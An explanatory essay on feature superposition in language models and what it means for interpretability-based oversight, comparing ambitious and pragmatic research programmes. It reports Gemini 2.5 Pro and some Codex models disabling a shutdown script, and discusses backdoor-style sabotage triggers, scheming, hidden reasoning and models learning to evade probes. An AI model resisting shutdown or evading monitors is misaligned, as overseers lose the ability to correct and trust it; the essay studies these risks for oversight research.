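# Which overlaps between features matter for AI oversight

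## How features overlap inside a model and why overseers care

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Developers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numbers on which a model's behaviour depends, and nobody has a record of what those numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out their meaning by studying a network's internal workings. Overseers, the people who judge whether a model is safe to use and correct it if it is not, care about the results because testing a model from outside covers only the situations that somebody thought to test.

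A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them separate, so its internal signals for different concepts overlap. This is one of the field's main difficulties, because reading one concept's signal can pick up others, and editing it can disturb them. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap hinders oversight.

### Activations and feature directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). One can treat a list of m numbers as a point in m-dimensional space, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. In the transformer, the standard design for language models, researchers most often study the residual stream, a running total that layers read from and add their output to.

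A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "this passage mentions a dog". The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network stores each feature's value along a fixed direction in activation space. If d features have values f₁ to f_d and directions w₁ to w_d, the activation vector h is then approximately a weighted sum:

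h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

A French text about a dog produces a vector that contains some of the French direction and some of the dog direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats the hypothesis that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. In some models, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle, which a separate direction for each day describes badly.

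The inner product of two directions measures how much they overlap. For unit-length directions, it is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point opposite ways. Two features at right angles do not interfere with each other, because moving along one direction does not change the value along the other.

### Storing more features than dimensions

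A space of m dimensions holds at most m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer with m dimensions stores more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed this in very small networks. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

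Features that are rarely active are rarely active together, so their overlap causes interference only occasionally, while the network always has the extra features available. Large spaces also help, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, links the idea to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers a signal with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements.

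Researchers noticed early on that individual neurons, the single coordinates of certain layers, often respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain this, because with five directions in two coordinates, each coordinate has to serve several features. But a neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and practice, gives a two-dimensional example. If feature 1 starts on neuron 1 and feature 2 on neuron 2, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes neuron 1 carry (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and neuron 2 carry (f₁ + f₂)/√2. Each neuron now looks mixed because the feature directions no longer line up with the neurons. The two directions are still perpendicular, though, so the features don't overlap, and reading along those directions returns f₁ and f₂ exactly.

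Neurons that respond to several features also appear in networks with more dimensions than they need, because random initialization can put several features on one neuron. This is one reason Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though most work on the subject treats it as true.

### What overlap does to a reading

Suppose an analyst wants the value of feature i and takes the inner product of the activations with its direction, w_i. With unit-length directions and nothing else in the activations, the answer is

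f_i + the sum, over every other feature j, of (overlap of i and j) × f_j

The first term is the signal. The rest is interference, the effect of overlap on a reading. (Some papers use "interference" for the overlap itself.) In the pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant features at 144 degrees. If a feature is off and one neighbour is active at strength 1, the reading is 0.31 instead of 0. If one of the distant features is active instead, the reading is −0.81.

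The large negative error is easier to deal with, because if a feature can only be zero or positive, a ReLU clips the −0.81 to zero. The smaller positive error remains and looks like a weak activation of the feature. For this reason, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive inner products as the harmful kind. But they are not always harmful between features that tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress the lists of words found in Wikipedia passages. The network's representation of "December" contributed to its reconstruction of "Christmas", and the contribution was mostly right because the two words often appear together.

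So an analyst cannot tell from overlap alone whether a feature can be read. Prieto and colleagues propose that a set of features is in superposition if each feature overlaps at least one other in the set and a single decoder can read all of them back to within a stated tolerance. The survey by Shi and colleagues adopts this definition. The decoder's success is measured by R², the share of a feature's variance that it accounts for. R² is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average.

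### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example in Shi and colleagues already contains much of what makes the subject awkward. Take two features, each of which is either 0 or 1, and each of which is on with probability p, independently of the other. Store both in a single number:

h = f₁ − f₂

Their directions are +1 and −1, which is as much overlap as two directions can have. Now read them back with a ReLU, taking the positive part of h as f₁ and the positive part of −h as f₂. If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the reading is right. If only the second is on, h is −1 and the reading is right again. It also works if neither is on. The one failure comes when both are on: they cancel, h is 0, and the decoder reports that nothing is there. This happens with probability p², and dividing that error by the variance of a feature, p(1 − p), gives

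R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

For features that are on one time in a hundred, that is about 0.99. Two rare features can therefore share one dimension completely and still be read almost perfectly. The remaining errors all occur when both features are on, and no decoder can correct them, because the shared dimension has the same value when both are on as when neither is.

A linear reader can only scale h and add a constant. Half of the variance in h comes from f₁ and half from f₂, and a linear reader cannot separate the two. Its best estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, this estimate is 0.51 when only f₁ is on (the true value is 1) and −0.49 when only f₂ is on (the true value is 0). R² is 1/2 for every p, so making the features rarer does not help.

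One readout method can therefore recover almost all of a stored number while another recovers only about half of it. The most common detection tool in the field is a linear readout, and a poor score from it does not show that the model lacks the feature.

The example also shows why a network would learn such an arrangement. If the dimension represented only f₁ and the network always output 0 for f₂, the average squared error would be p. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below one half and fifty times lower when p is one in a hundred.

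### A floor under the total

One might hope that better training would arrange the directions so that the overlap went away. It cannot, as long as features outnumber dimensions. For d directions of unit length in m dimensions, add up the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs. Shi and colleagues give the classical bound:

total squared overlap ≥ d(d − m)/m

The proof uses the d-by-d table of inner products between the directions. Each direction's inner product with itself is 1, so the diagonal entries add up to d, and so do the eigenvalues. At most m eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of all the squared entries in the table equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least d²/m. The diagonal contributes d to this sum, so the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least d(d − m)/m.

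For five features in two dimensions, the minimum total squared overlap is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the pentagon reaches it. Other arrangements can shift overlap from one pair to another, but none can bring the total below 7.5. In larger spaces, the overlap between each pair can be much smaller. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum total is 90,000, but there are almost a hundred million ordered pairs, so spreading it evenly gives each pair an overlap of about 0.03.

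Unless the layer is made wider or the model represents fewer features, the overlap remains, and the analyst has to sort it out. A better reader recovers part of the loss. In the pentagon, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, reading each one along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5 times that variance, and the best possible linear reader reduces this to 3 times. Reducing it further takes a reader that uses the fact that features are rarely active, as the ReLU did. In theory, if up to k features can be active at once, a single linear map that must read every such combination needs a layer whose width grows roughly with k², while methods that search for the few active features can work with a width that grows roughly with k.

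The lower bound applies to the total overlap and doesn't determine which pairs of features overlap. In trained toy models, the features that matter most to the training objective tend to get their own dimensions, while less important ones share. A feature that matters to an overseer, such as "this answer is a lie", may matter less to the training objective, so it isn't guaranteed to be well separated from other features. The damage that overlap does to the model's behaviour also depends on how later layers read the activations, so it can't be calculated from the bound alone.

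### Tools for reading and changing activations

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to analyze a network. The first is to break the network into components and then work out what each one does. The second is to start with a concept and look for the components that correspond to it. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for the first approach, and probes are the main tool for the second. Steering and ablation are used as tests in both.

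A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that an analyst trains on activations from one site in the model. Its encoder turns the m activations into a much longer list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a latent. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction from a learned dictionary and adds up the results. In the standard version, training penalises the squared difference between that sum and the original activations. It also penalises the total size of the coefficients, so that the SAE uses few latents for each activation vector. The ReLU reader of f₁ − f₂ is in effect an SAE with two latents. Training uses no labels, so people or another language model name each latent afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most. Latents are not called features because a latent may or may not match a feature that the model uses. The largest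 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live, and neither figure is a count of the model's features.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property, chosen in advance, from a model's activations. The analyst collects examples with and without the property, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Probes take little compute, and a successful one shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels. If it predicts those nearly as well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

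Steering changes a model's activations while it runs by adding a multiple of a chosen direction. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE latent, or the difference between average activations in two sets of examples, such as requests the model refuses and requests it accepts. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added harmful intent to the prompts, accuracy fell to 48.1%, and steering against a single refusal latent brought it back to 93%. This is strong evidence that the latent influences behaviour on those questions. The researchers did not report a broad check of what else the intervention changed. Such a check would be useful because pushing along one direction also changes the reading of every feature that overlaps it. In the one-dimensional example, adding 1 to h to switch on f₁ would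 erase f₂ if f₂ were already on.

Ablation means removing a component or a direction from a model and measuring how its behaviour changes. To ablate a direction, the analyst subtracts from the activations whatever part of them lies along it. If behaviour suffers, the model was relying on something there. In one study, ablating a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters but by 0.2% in a model of 6.9 billion. The larger model's neuron also detects French, but little depends on it. Even when ablation has no effect, the model may still use the information, because a second copy elsewhere can take over. Overlap is a problem for ablation as it is for steering. If h = f₁ − f₂, removing the direction of f₁ also removes f₂.

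### Six claims about a feature

Because these tools show different things, the claim "we found the deception feature" can mean a correlation, an explanation, or something in between. Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels.

| Level | What it claims | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| L1, representation | The activations carry information about the feature | A decoder beats a predictor that does not see the activations |
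| L2, accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can read the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe reaches the required R² |
| L3, identification | The analyst has found the feature's actual direction, up to sign and scale | Directions learned from activations match the true ones in a model where those are known |
| L4, functional substitution | A reconstruction can stand in for the activations | The model behaves the same with the SAE's output in their place |
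| L5, causal deployment | The feature moves behaviour by the route that the analyst describes | Steering or ablation has the expected effect through that route |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account explains the computation | It predicts the results of new interventions to which nobody fitted it |

The levels indicate how much a claim asserts, and a claim at a higher level does not always imply the lower ones. An analyst can read a feature's value accurately (L2) while several sets of directions explain the same data equally well, which leaves L3 open. A reconstruction can preserve the model's output (L4) but compute it differently from the model, in which case L6 fails. An L2 claim is meaningful only for a specified decoder, since in the two-feature example it holds for a ReLU but fails for a linear probe.

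### What oversight asks for

Sharkey and colleagues write that the field's goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. These goals determine what an overseer needs from the tools, and some require more than others.

Detection requires the least, since a monitor that raises an alarm when a model is about to help with a weapon can work at L1 or L2 if its error rates are known and hold in use. The direction it reads need not be the one the model acts on, as long as the two stay correlated. Intervention needs L5 and evidence that the edit does not change other behaviour. Explaining why a model did something, well enough to predict what it would do if circumstances changed, needs L6.

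An overseer may also want to rule out a hidden goal or a concealed response to a rare trigger, which is harder in a different way. Alignment audits, which investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, address this problem. All six levels describe a feature that somebody has already thought of or found. A failed probe cannot show that something is absent, because that depends on coverage, the share of the model's features or computation that an analysis accounts for, and on whether the rest could contain it.

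Supporters of what Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability argue that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures, so researchers must work towards separating and explaining everything a model represents. Supporters of pragmatic interpretability think safety work does not need full understanding. Their approach to overlap is to start with particular dangerous behaviours and untangle only the features relevant to them.

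## The case for separating every feature

Supporters of ambitious interpretability start from the claims an overseer would most like to make about a model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who helped start mechanistic interpretability as a field, gives two examples in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023): that a model will never lie, and that it will never manipulate us. Such claims cover everything a model might do, including on inputs nobody has tried. Machine learning usually deals with average performance over a known range of inputs, but a model that very rarely lies on average can still lie every time a particular rare situation comes up.

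### A list to check behaviour against

Olah suggests that overseers could go through a complete set of features one by one. Nobody can list every input that a language model might receive. But if all of the model's behaviour comes from a finite set of features, a statement about every feature in some sense covers all of that behaviour. Researchers call this strategy enumerative safety.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) compares a complete list of a model's features to the "for all" of formal logic. Elhage and colleagues also expect such a list to help with dangers that nobody has thought of, since an auditor who works through every entry will find things they were not looking for.

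Elhage and colleagues propose testing whether any deception feature takes part in specified circuits, which might include the ones that determine what the model tells its user. They point out that checking only whether a deception feature exists is the wrong test, because a model that represents the world will also represent deception. A model needs the concept to follow the plot of a detective novel, for example. The analyst therefore needs to know both which features exist and what each one does.

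Overlap makes it hard to list the features. If every feature had its own neuron, listing the neurons would be enough. If the features lay along perpendicular directions that did not line up with the neurons, an analyst could find one, remove it from the activations and look for the next in what was left. This fails when directions overlap. In the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions, removing one feature's direction leaves a single dimension, and the other four features lie along it, two pointing each way. Removing a second direction leaves nothing, with three features still missing from the list.

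Conversely, an analyst who knew all the directions could use compressed sensing to recover the features' values, as long as few were active at once. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem. One solution would be to train models that have no superposition. In their toy models, a penalty on the size of the activations achieves this, but the models then perform worse. The drop in performance could be large in a real language model, because so many of its features are rare. For example, the researchers note that language models store facts about some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and find the directions afterwards, as sparse autoencoders try to do.

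Elhage and colleagues also considered the easier goal of understanding a model only on a narrow set of inputs. Toy models often give perpendicular directions to features that tend to occur together, so an analyst might find a few features that do not interfere with one another on those inputs. The researchers doubt that this can support claims about safety, which have to hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it. In the example of two features in one dimension, where h = f₁ − f₂, an analyst who studies only inputs on which f₂ is off will find that h appears to represent only f₁, and the data will contain no sign of f₂.

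Olah calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative, and says there is a significant chance it won't work. He would be content to rule out "deliberate" failures, but he does not know how to define them.

### Why not look for the behaviour directly

An overseer worried about deception could train a probe for it instead of listing every feature. Olah objects that a large network contains much computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis, so an analyst who starts with a hypothesis will often find support for it even when it is wrong.

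His example comes from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks reliably contain a detector for dog heads. A layer just before it has detectors for snouts, fur, eyes and so on, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A dog-head probe trained on that earlier layer will work, because the probe itself adds up the snout, the fur and the eyes. The analyst will then report a dog-head detector in a layer where the network has not yet computed one.

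Of the six levels of claim, this probe supports L2 (a linear decoder can read the property) but not L3 (the analyst has found the feature's own direction). A picture with a snout, fur and eyes in the wrong arrangement might set off the probe but not the network's real dog detector. Subtracting the probe's direction to make the network ignore dogs would also weaken its detectors for snouts and fur, which it presumably needs for other animals. The example is weaker evidence against using probes as alarms, which only need to stay correlated with the property. A deception probe could go wrong in the same way if it read an ingredient of deception that honest answers also need, such as the model's estimate of what the user believes.

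Olah prefers to start with small parts and build up. If a circuit is small enough, an analyst can settle a claim about its behaviour by mathematical reasoning. Olah does not expect researchers to stay at that level. Mathematicians seldom work from axioms and programmers seldom work in machine instructions, but both can go back to them to check a doubtful claim.

### What full understanding would add

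In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote for himself, not his team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, published the same month, Neel Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had turned away from that goal.

Gao compares current methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each statement gives the programmer only a few bits of information, and together they can give a misleading picture. A proper debugger shows the program's state directly, and programmers who switch to one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a similar view into a model would matter most where its behaviour fits several explanations, for instance if it may be scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others).

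His other main reason is that future AI systems will probably look very different from today's. A developer who knows why a method works has a better idea of which changes would break it than one who only changed settings until a problem disappeared. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's statement of its new approach, makes the point more broadly, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a good argument for basic research, but it does not favour listing features over any other kind.

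Gao also thinks researchers can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. To test a description of a feature, they can predict the feature's activations from the description alone, replace the real values in the model with these predictions, and check whether the model performs as well as before. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which swaps in values from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation left something out. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests.

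Gao treats the zeros as a sign that there is much room for improvement. They also mean that no current explanation comes close to supporting a claim about what a model will never do. He acknowledges that they create an incentive problem too, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test does more work for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, contains a related complaint about the alternative, which is to require that interpretability beat simpler methods on practical tasks. Work that passes that test then survives whether or not it produced understanding, according to the post.

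One commenter on Gao's post argued that many practical safety methods look for a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards models that stop producing the signal even if they still behave badly. The commenter thinks this problem grows more slowly if developers use the signal only to compare training methods and never train on it, but still expects it to limit what the safety methods can do. Deeper understanding might let developers find and correct the cause of a problem, and might provide signals that are harder to evade.

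However, some evidence suggests that a probe can keep working under heavy optimisation even if nobody has separated every feature. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an experiment in which the company used a probe to reward a model for hallucinating less. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, so training could affect its readings only by changing the text. The reward remained effective over billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model afterwards. Hallucination is only one behaviour, though, and it is easier to study than scheming.

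### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

Another commenter on Gao's post objects to the goal itself, arguing that full understanding is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system. The commenter's reason is that the world is very detailed, models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all. Even a person with unlimited time who looked up only the parts relevant to a question would face this problem. To be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would again require them to consider all the detail.

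The remaining hope is that good but inconclusive arguments would still be much more reliable than pragmatic methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but two discoveries made it look harder. One is self-repair, in which later components compensate when an analyst removes an earlier one. The other is negative heads, which are components that lower the probability of the answer the model gives. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call this fallback ambitious, since pragmatic researchers want reliable but inconclusive arguments too.

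The worry about detail is justified, because a full list of a model's concepts could be too long for one person to read. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If each concept had a ten-word label, the list would run to ten billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to finish it, and the list would still leave out the connections between concepts.

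Olah hopes that nobody will have to read the list that way, because features often come in families. Vision models have sets of detectors that differ only in orientation, size or hue, and some language models have neurons for a particular token in a particular language. Someone who knows the pattern can understand the family without studying each member. Some features also recur across models, so part of the work would carry over. These regularities make a model easier to describe, but they are less useful to an auditor trying to rule something out, because a hidden response to a rare trigger could be an exception to the pattern.

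AI systems could do the reading instead. Olah thinks this may prove necessary, but he would prefer an analysis that people can follow themselves. He also asks whether overseers should trust the model that does the auditing.

A model might also hide its reasoning in a form that no auditor could decode. Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepts that this is possible in principle, since cryptography can hide what a program does from any feasible inspection. He doubts that ordinary training produces such programs, because networks can learn only a special class of algorithms from data. He also points out that engineers have verified important programs, including versions of the Linux kernel, even though no method can verify every possible program.

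Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, and defends the attempt as a large bet with a large payoff. The objection weakens the original reason for wanting a complete list. If the most that anyone can show is that a model very probably will not deceive people, a targeted analysis might show the same thing with less effort, and supporters of the ambitious approach have to explain what examining the rest of the model would add. The objection does not show that the work is useless, and the commenter who raised it wants most of it to continue.

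### Whether a model is a list of features

Lewis Smith, who was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team when he wrote his critique, doubts that a complete list of features would fully describe a model. He accepts a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks store many features as directions. Enumerative safety also requires that everything the model represents lie along some direction, and that each direction have a single meaning people can understand on its own. Smith calls this the strong feature hypothesis and suspects that many researchers rely on it without quite believing it.

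Deciding what counts as a single meaning is hard. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and it is unclear whether a model should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound". Smith also describes a model that uses six directions to store an object's colour (red, blue or green) and its shape (circle, triangle or square) separately. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might learn nine latents, one for each combination, such as "red circle". Each latent would have a clear label, but the longer list would be a worse account of how the model works. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for every example in its training data. Gao himself had pointed out that this would be uninteresting.

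Some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. An analyst who tried to label a feature like this in a language model by looking at the texts that activate it would probably fail.

Smith's most serious point for safety is that a system can act on something it does not represent anywhere. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because a search 200 moves deep gave better results, it may not store that reason anywhere. Bacteria behave as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate reactions, none of which represents that goal. A language model might likewise deceive people because of how its parts work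 together, without having a deception feature. An auditor could then read the entire list of features and miss the deception. Checking which circuits the deception features belong to would not help, because that check also starts by finding those features.

Smith, who has worked on sparse autoencoders, thinks the search for features can turn up real examples of worrying behaviour, but he objects to treating a catalogue of features as a guarantee. Goodfire also acknowledges part of the problem, which is that researchers do not yet know how to handle curved representations, such as the circle that represents the weekdays, without substantial effort.

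Lee Sharkey, now at Goodfire, and his collaborators have responded by changing what counts as a feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents a method that splits up a network's parameters, the fixed numbers that training sets, instead of its activations. The aim is to define features in terms of mechanisms, the parts of the network that do the computing. The reason, according to Goodfire's summary of the later work, is that reading a model's activations does not immediately explain the computations that produced them.

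Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version of the method to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each of the model's weight matrices as a sum of very simple pieces plus a remainder. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on overlapping features. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each input. Training favours solutions in which few pieces matter at a time and removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the model's output unchanged.

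The requirement about combinations guards against counting pieces as unused when their effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unused, even though removing either one alone shifts the output by 5. Since there are far too many combinations to try them all, the researchers use random ones and ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

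This partly answers Smith. The pieces and the remainder add up exactly to the original network, so no part of it lies outside the decomposition. If the method works, a counter or a search procedure should appear among the mechanisms even if no single direction in the activations represents it. Someone would still have to recognise that a large set of harmless-looking mechanisms amounts to deception. The estimates of which pieces matter also come from training on ordinary text, so they may be wrong for very different inputs, where a guarantee would be most useful.

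### The cost at frontier scale

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. The researchers' forum post announcing the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes their approach as "more-or-less ready" to use on models that people care about. A commenter there doubts that transformers are sparse enough for it, but would not be surprised if small ones had complete explanations that people could understand.

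Sharkey has since helped develop a version that needs less compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey write in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that decomposing a large model in full takes so much compute that it is expensive and risky. Their method separates only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs, which can range from a single prompt to a large subtask, and leaves everything else in one catch-all component. This gives up the main advantage of a full list, because the catch-all component could contain anything.

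Vaintrob agrees that listing everything would probably take too much compute, and he does not think it is desirable either. He hopes that networks resemble many physical systems, in which large-scale behaviour depends very little on small-scale detail. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the vibrations in its steel. Deception is a large-scale behaviour, and if only a few such behaviours are active for each token, checking every token for deception could take little compute. Vaintrob puts the chance that this account is true below 50%, and offers it only to show that the case against interpretability is not conclusive. The account does not support separating every feature, since it works only if most features can be ignored.

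Gao would start with small models and work up. His team trains models in which most connections are zero, and he accepts that this method cannot reach frontier scale. He thinks better measures could lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. How useful this is depends on how long researchers have before the most powerful systems arrive. The commenter who made the argument about optimisation thinks the ambitious programme could succeed in time, because AI may automate much of the work and those systems may be more than a few years away. Amodei, writing in April 2025, thought they could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

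Amodei's goal for interpretability at Anthropic is more modest than Olah's. In the long run he wants something like a brain scan for AI that has a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. His target for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". A tool could meet that standard without being able to show that a model will never lie.

Goodfire's position has also become more qualified. In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), the company said it believed people can build understandable frontier systems. In February 2026 it still wanted to push interpretability "as far as it can go", because its plan to guide what models learn during training depends on identifying their meaningful parts. But it expected to make useful progress without fully understanding any model, starting with broad traits such as caution and verbosity, which current tools can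 detect and change fairly easily.

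## The case for starting from dangerous behaviour

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to share the goal of understanding whole networks. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the team had dropped it. The team wants the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, to go well. It aims for work that is useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five. Because time is so short, the team thinks researchers should choose the safety problems they are best placed to help with and use whatever methods solve them. On this view, untangling features is worth the effort only where it helps with those problems.

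The team was also disappointed by its results. SAEs still failed to reproduce part of the activations, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. Models had begun to reason at length and use tools over many steps, which most interpretability methods handle badly. The team wants ambitious work to continue as one bet among several, judged like any other method by whether it helps with a task.

### From a safety goal to a test

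The team calls the safety goal behind a project its North Star. One example is detecting deception in future AI systems. Nobody can test a method on systems that do not exist yet, so researchers also need a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for the goal. For deception, the task might be to catch models lying in naturally arising situations, such as when a user asks a model whether it faked a test. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

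Researchers then try the simplest methods first (prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and steering) and turn to complicated ones only when these fail. The team's main example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it recognising tests. Of the methods compared, including SAEs, a direction taken from a single pair of prompts worked best.

Another team investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through a series of maths problems when it learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested confusion rather than self-preservation, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini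 always complied. This is good evidence that Gemini was confused, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

### Three meanings of "important"

A researcher who works this way leaves most features alone and concentrates on the important ones. "Important" can mean at least three things, and the dispute over overlap often slides between them:

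- A feature is important to the training loss if removing it raises the model's prediction error, averaged over the training text.
- It is important to one output if removing it changes a particular answer.
- It is important to a dangerous behaviour if removing it changes how often the model behaves that way, across the situations in which it could.

Suppose a model sabotages code whenever it sees a secret phrase, and the feature that recognises the phrase is active on one token in ten million. If removing the feature raises the loss by 5 on those tokens, the average loss rises by 0.0000005, which nobody would notice, but the sabotage depends entirely on the feature. Features for English grammar, by contrast, greatly affect the loss and every answer the model writes, including its lies, but they do not determine whether it lies.

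The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which holds the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It is content to ignore the tail or bound its effects. Supporters of the ambitious approach can answer that a model performs worse when an explanation leaves the tail out, but this doesn't show that the tail matters to deception. Although the team can explain several observed behaviours without the tail, a behaviour that nobody has seen yet might depend on it.

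The features that a probe relies on may not be important in any of these senses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, after telling the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked the latents of an SAE once by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 100 latents on the two lists had only 12 in common, though chance would have given fewer than one. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer to 13% of the statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%.

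In a set of 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and the model became no more accurate. The latents were therefore important to the output, but removing them did not make the model honest. An analyst who looked only at the flip rate might have concluded that they controlled the lying.

### Sparse autoencoders against a plain probe

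The DeepMind team spent the first half of 2024 improving SAEs by one main measure, how well they reproduced activations with few active latents. Nanda has since said that he learned little from this. The team then asked whether SAEs helped with a task that somebody outside interpretability would care about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the answer in March 2025. (Smith is the researcher who doubts that a list of features could fully describe a model.)

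The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can put weight on every dimension of the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents, each standing for a recognisable concept, should have less opportunity to do so.

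For training, the researchers took harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and ordinary ones from the Alpaca collection. They added four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The final test used different collections of prompts, two new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as asking for the text of a dangerous request in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 test examples. All the probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

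The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the final test.

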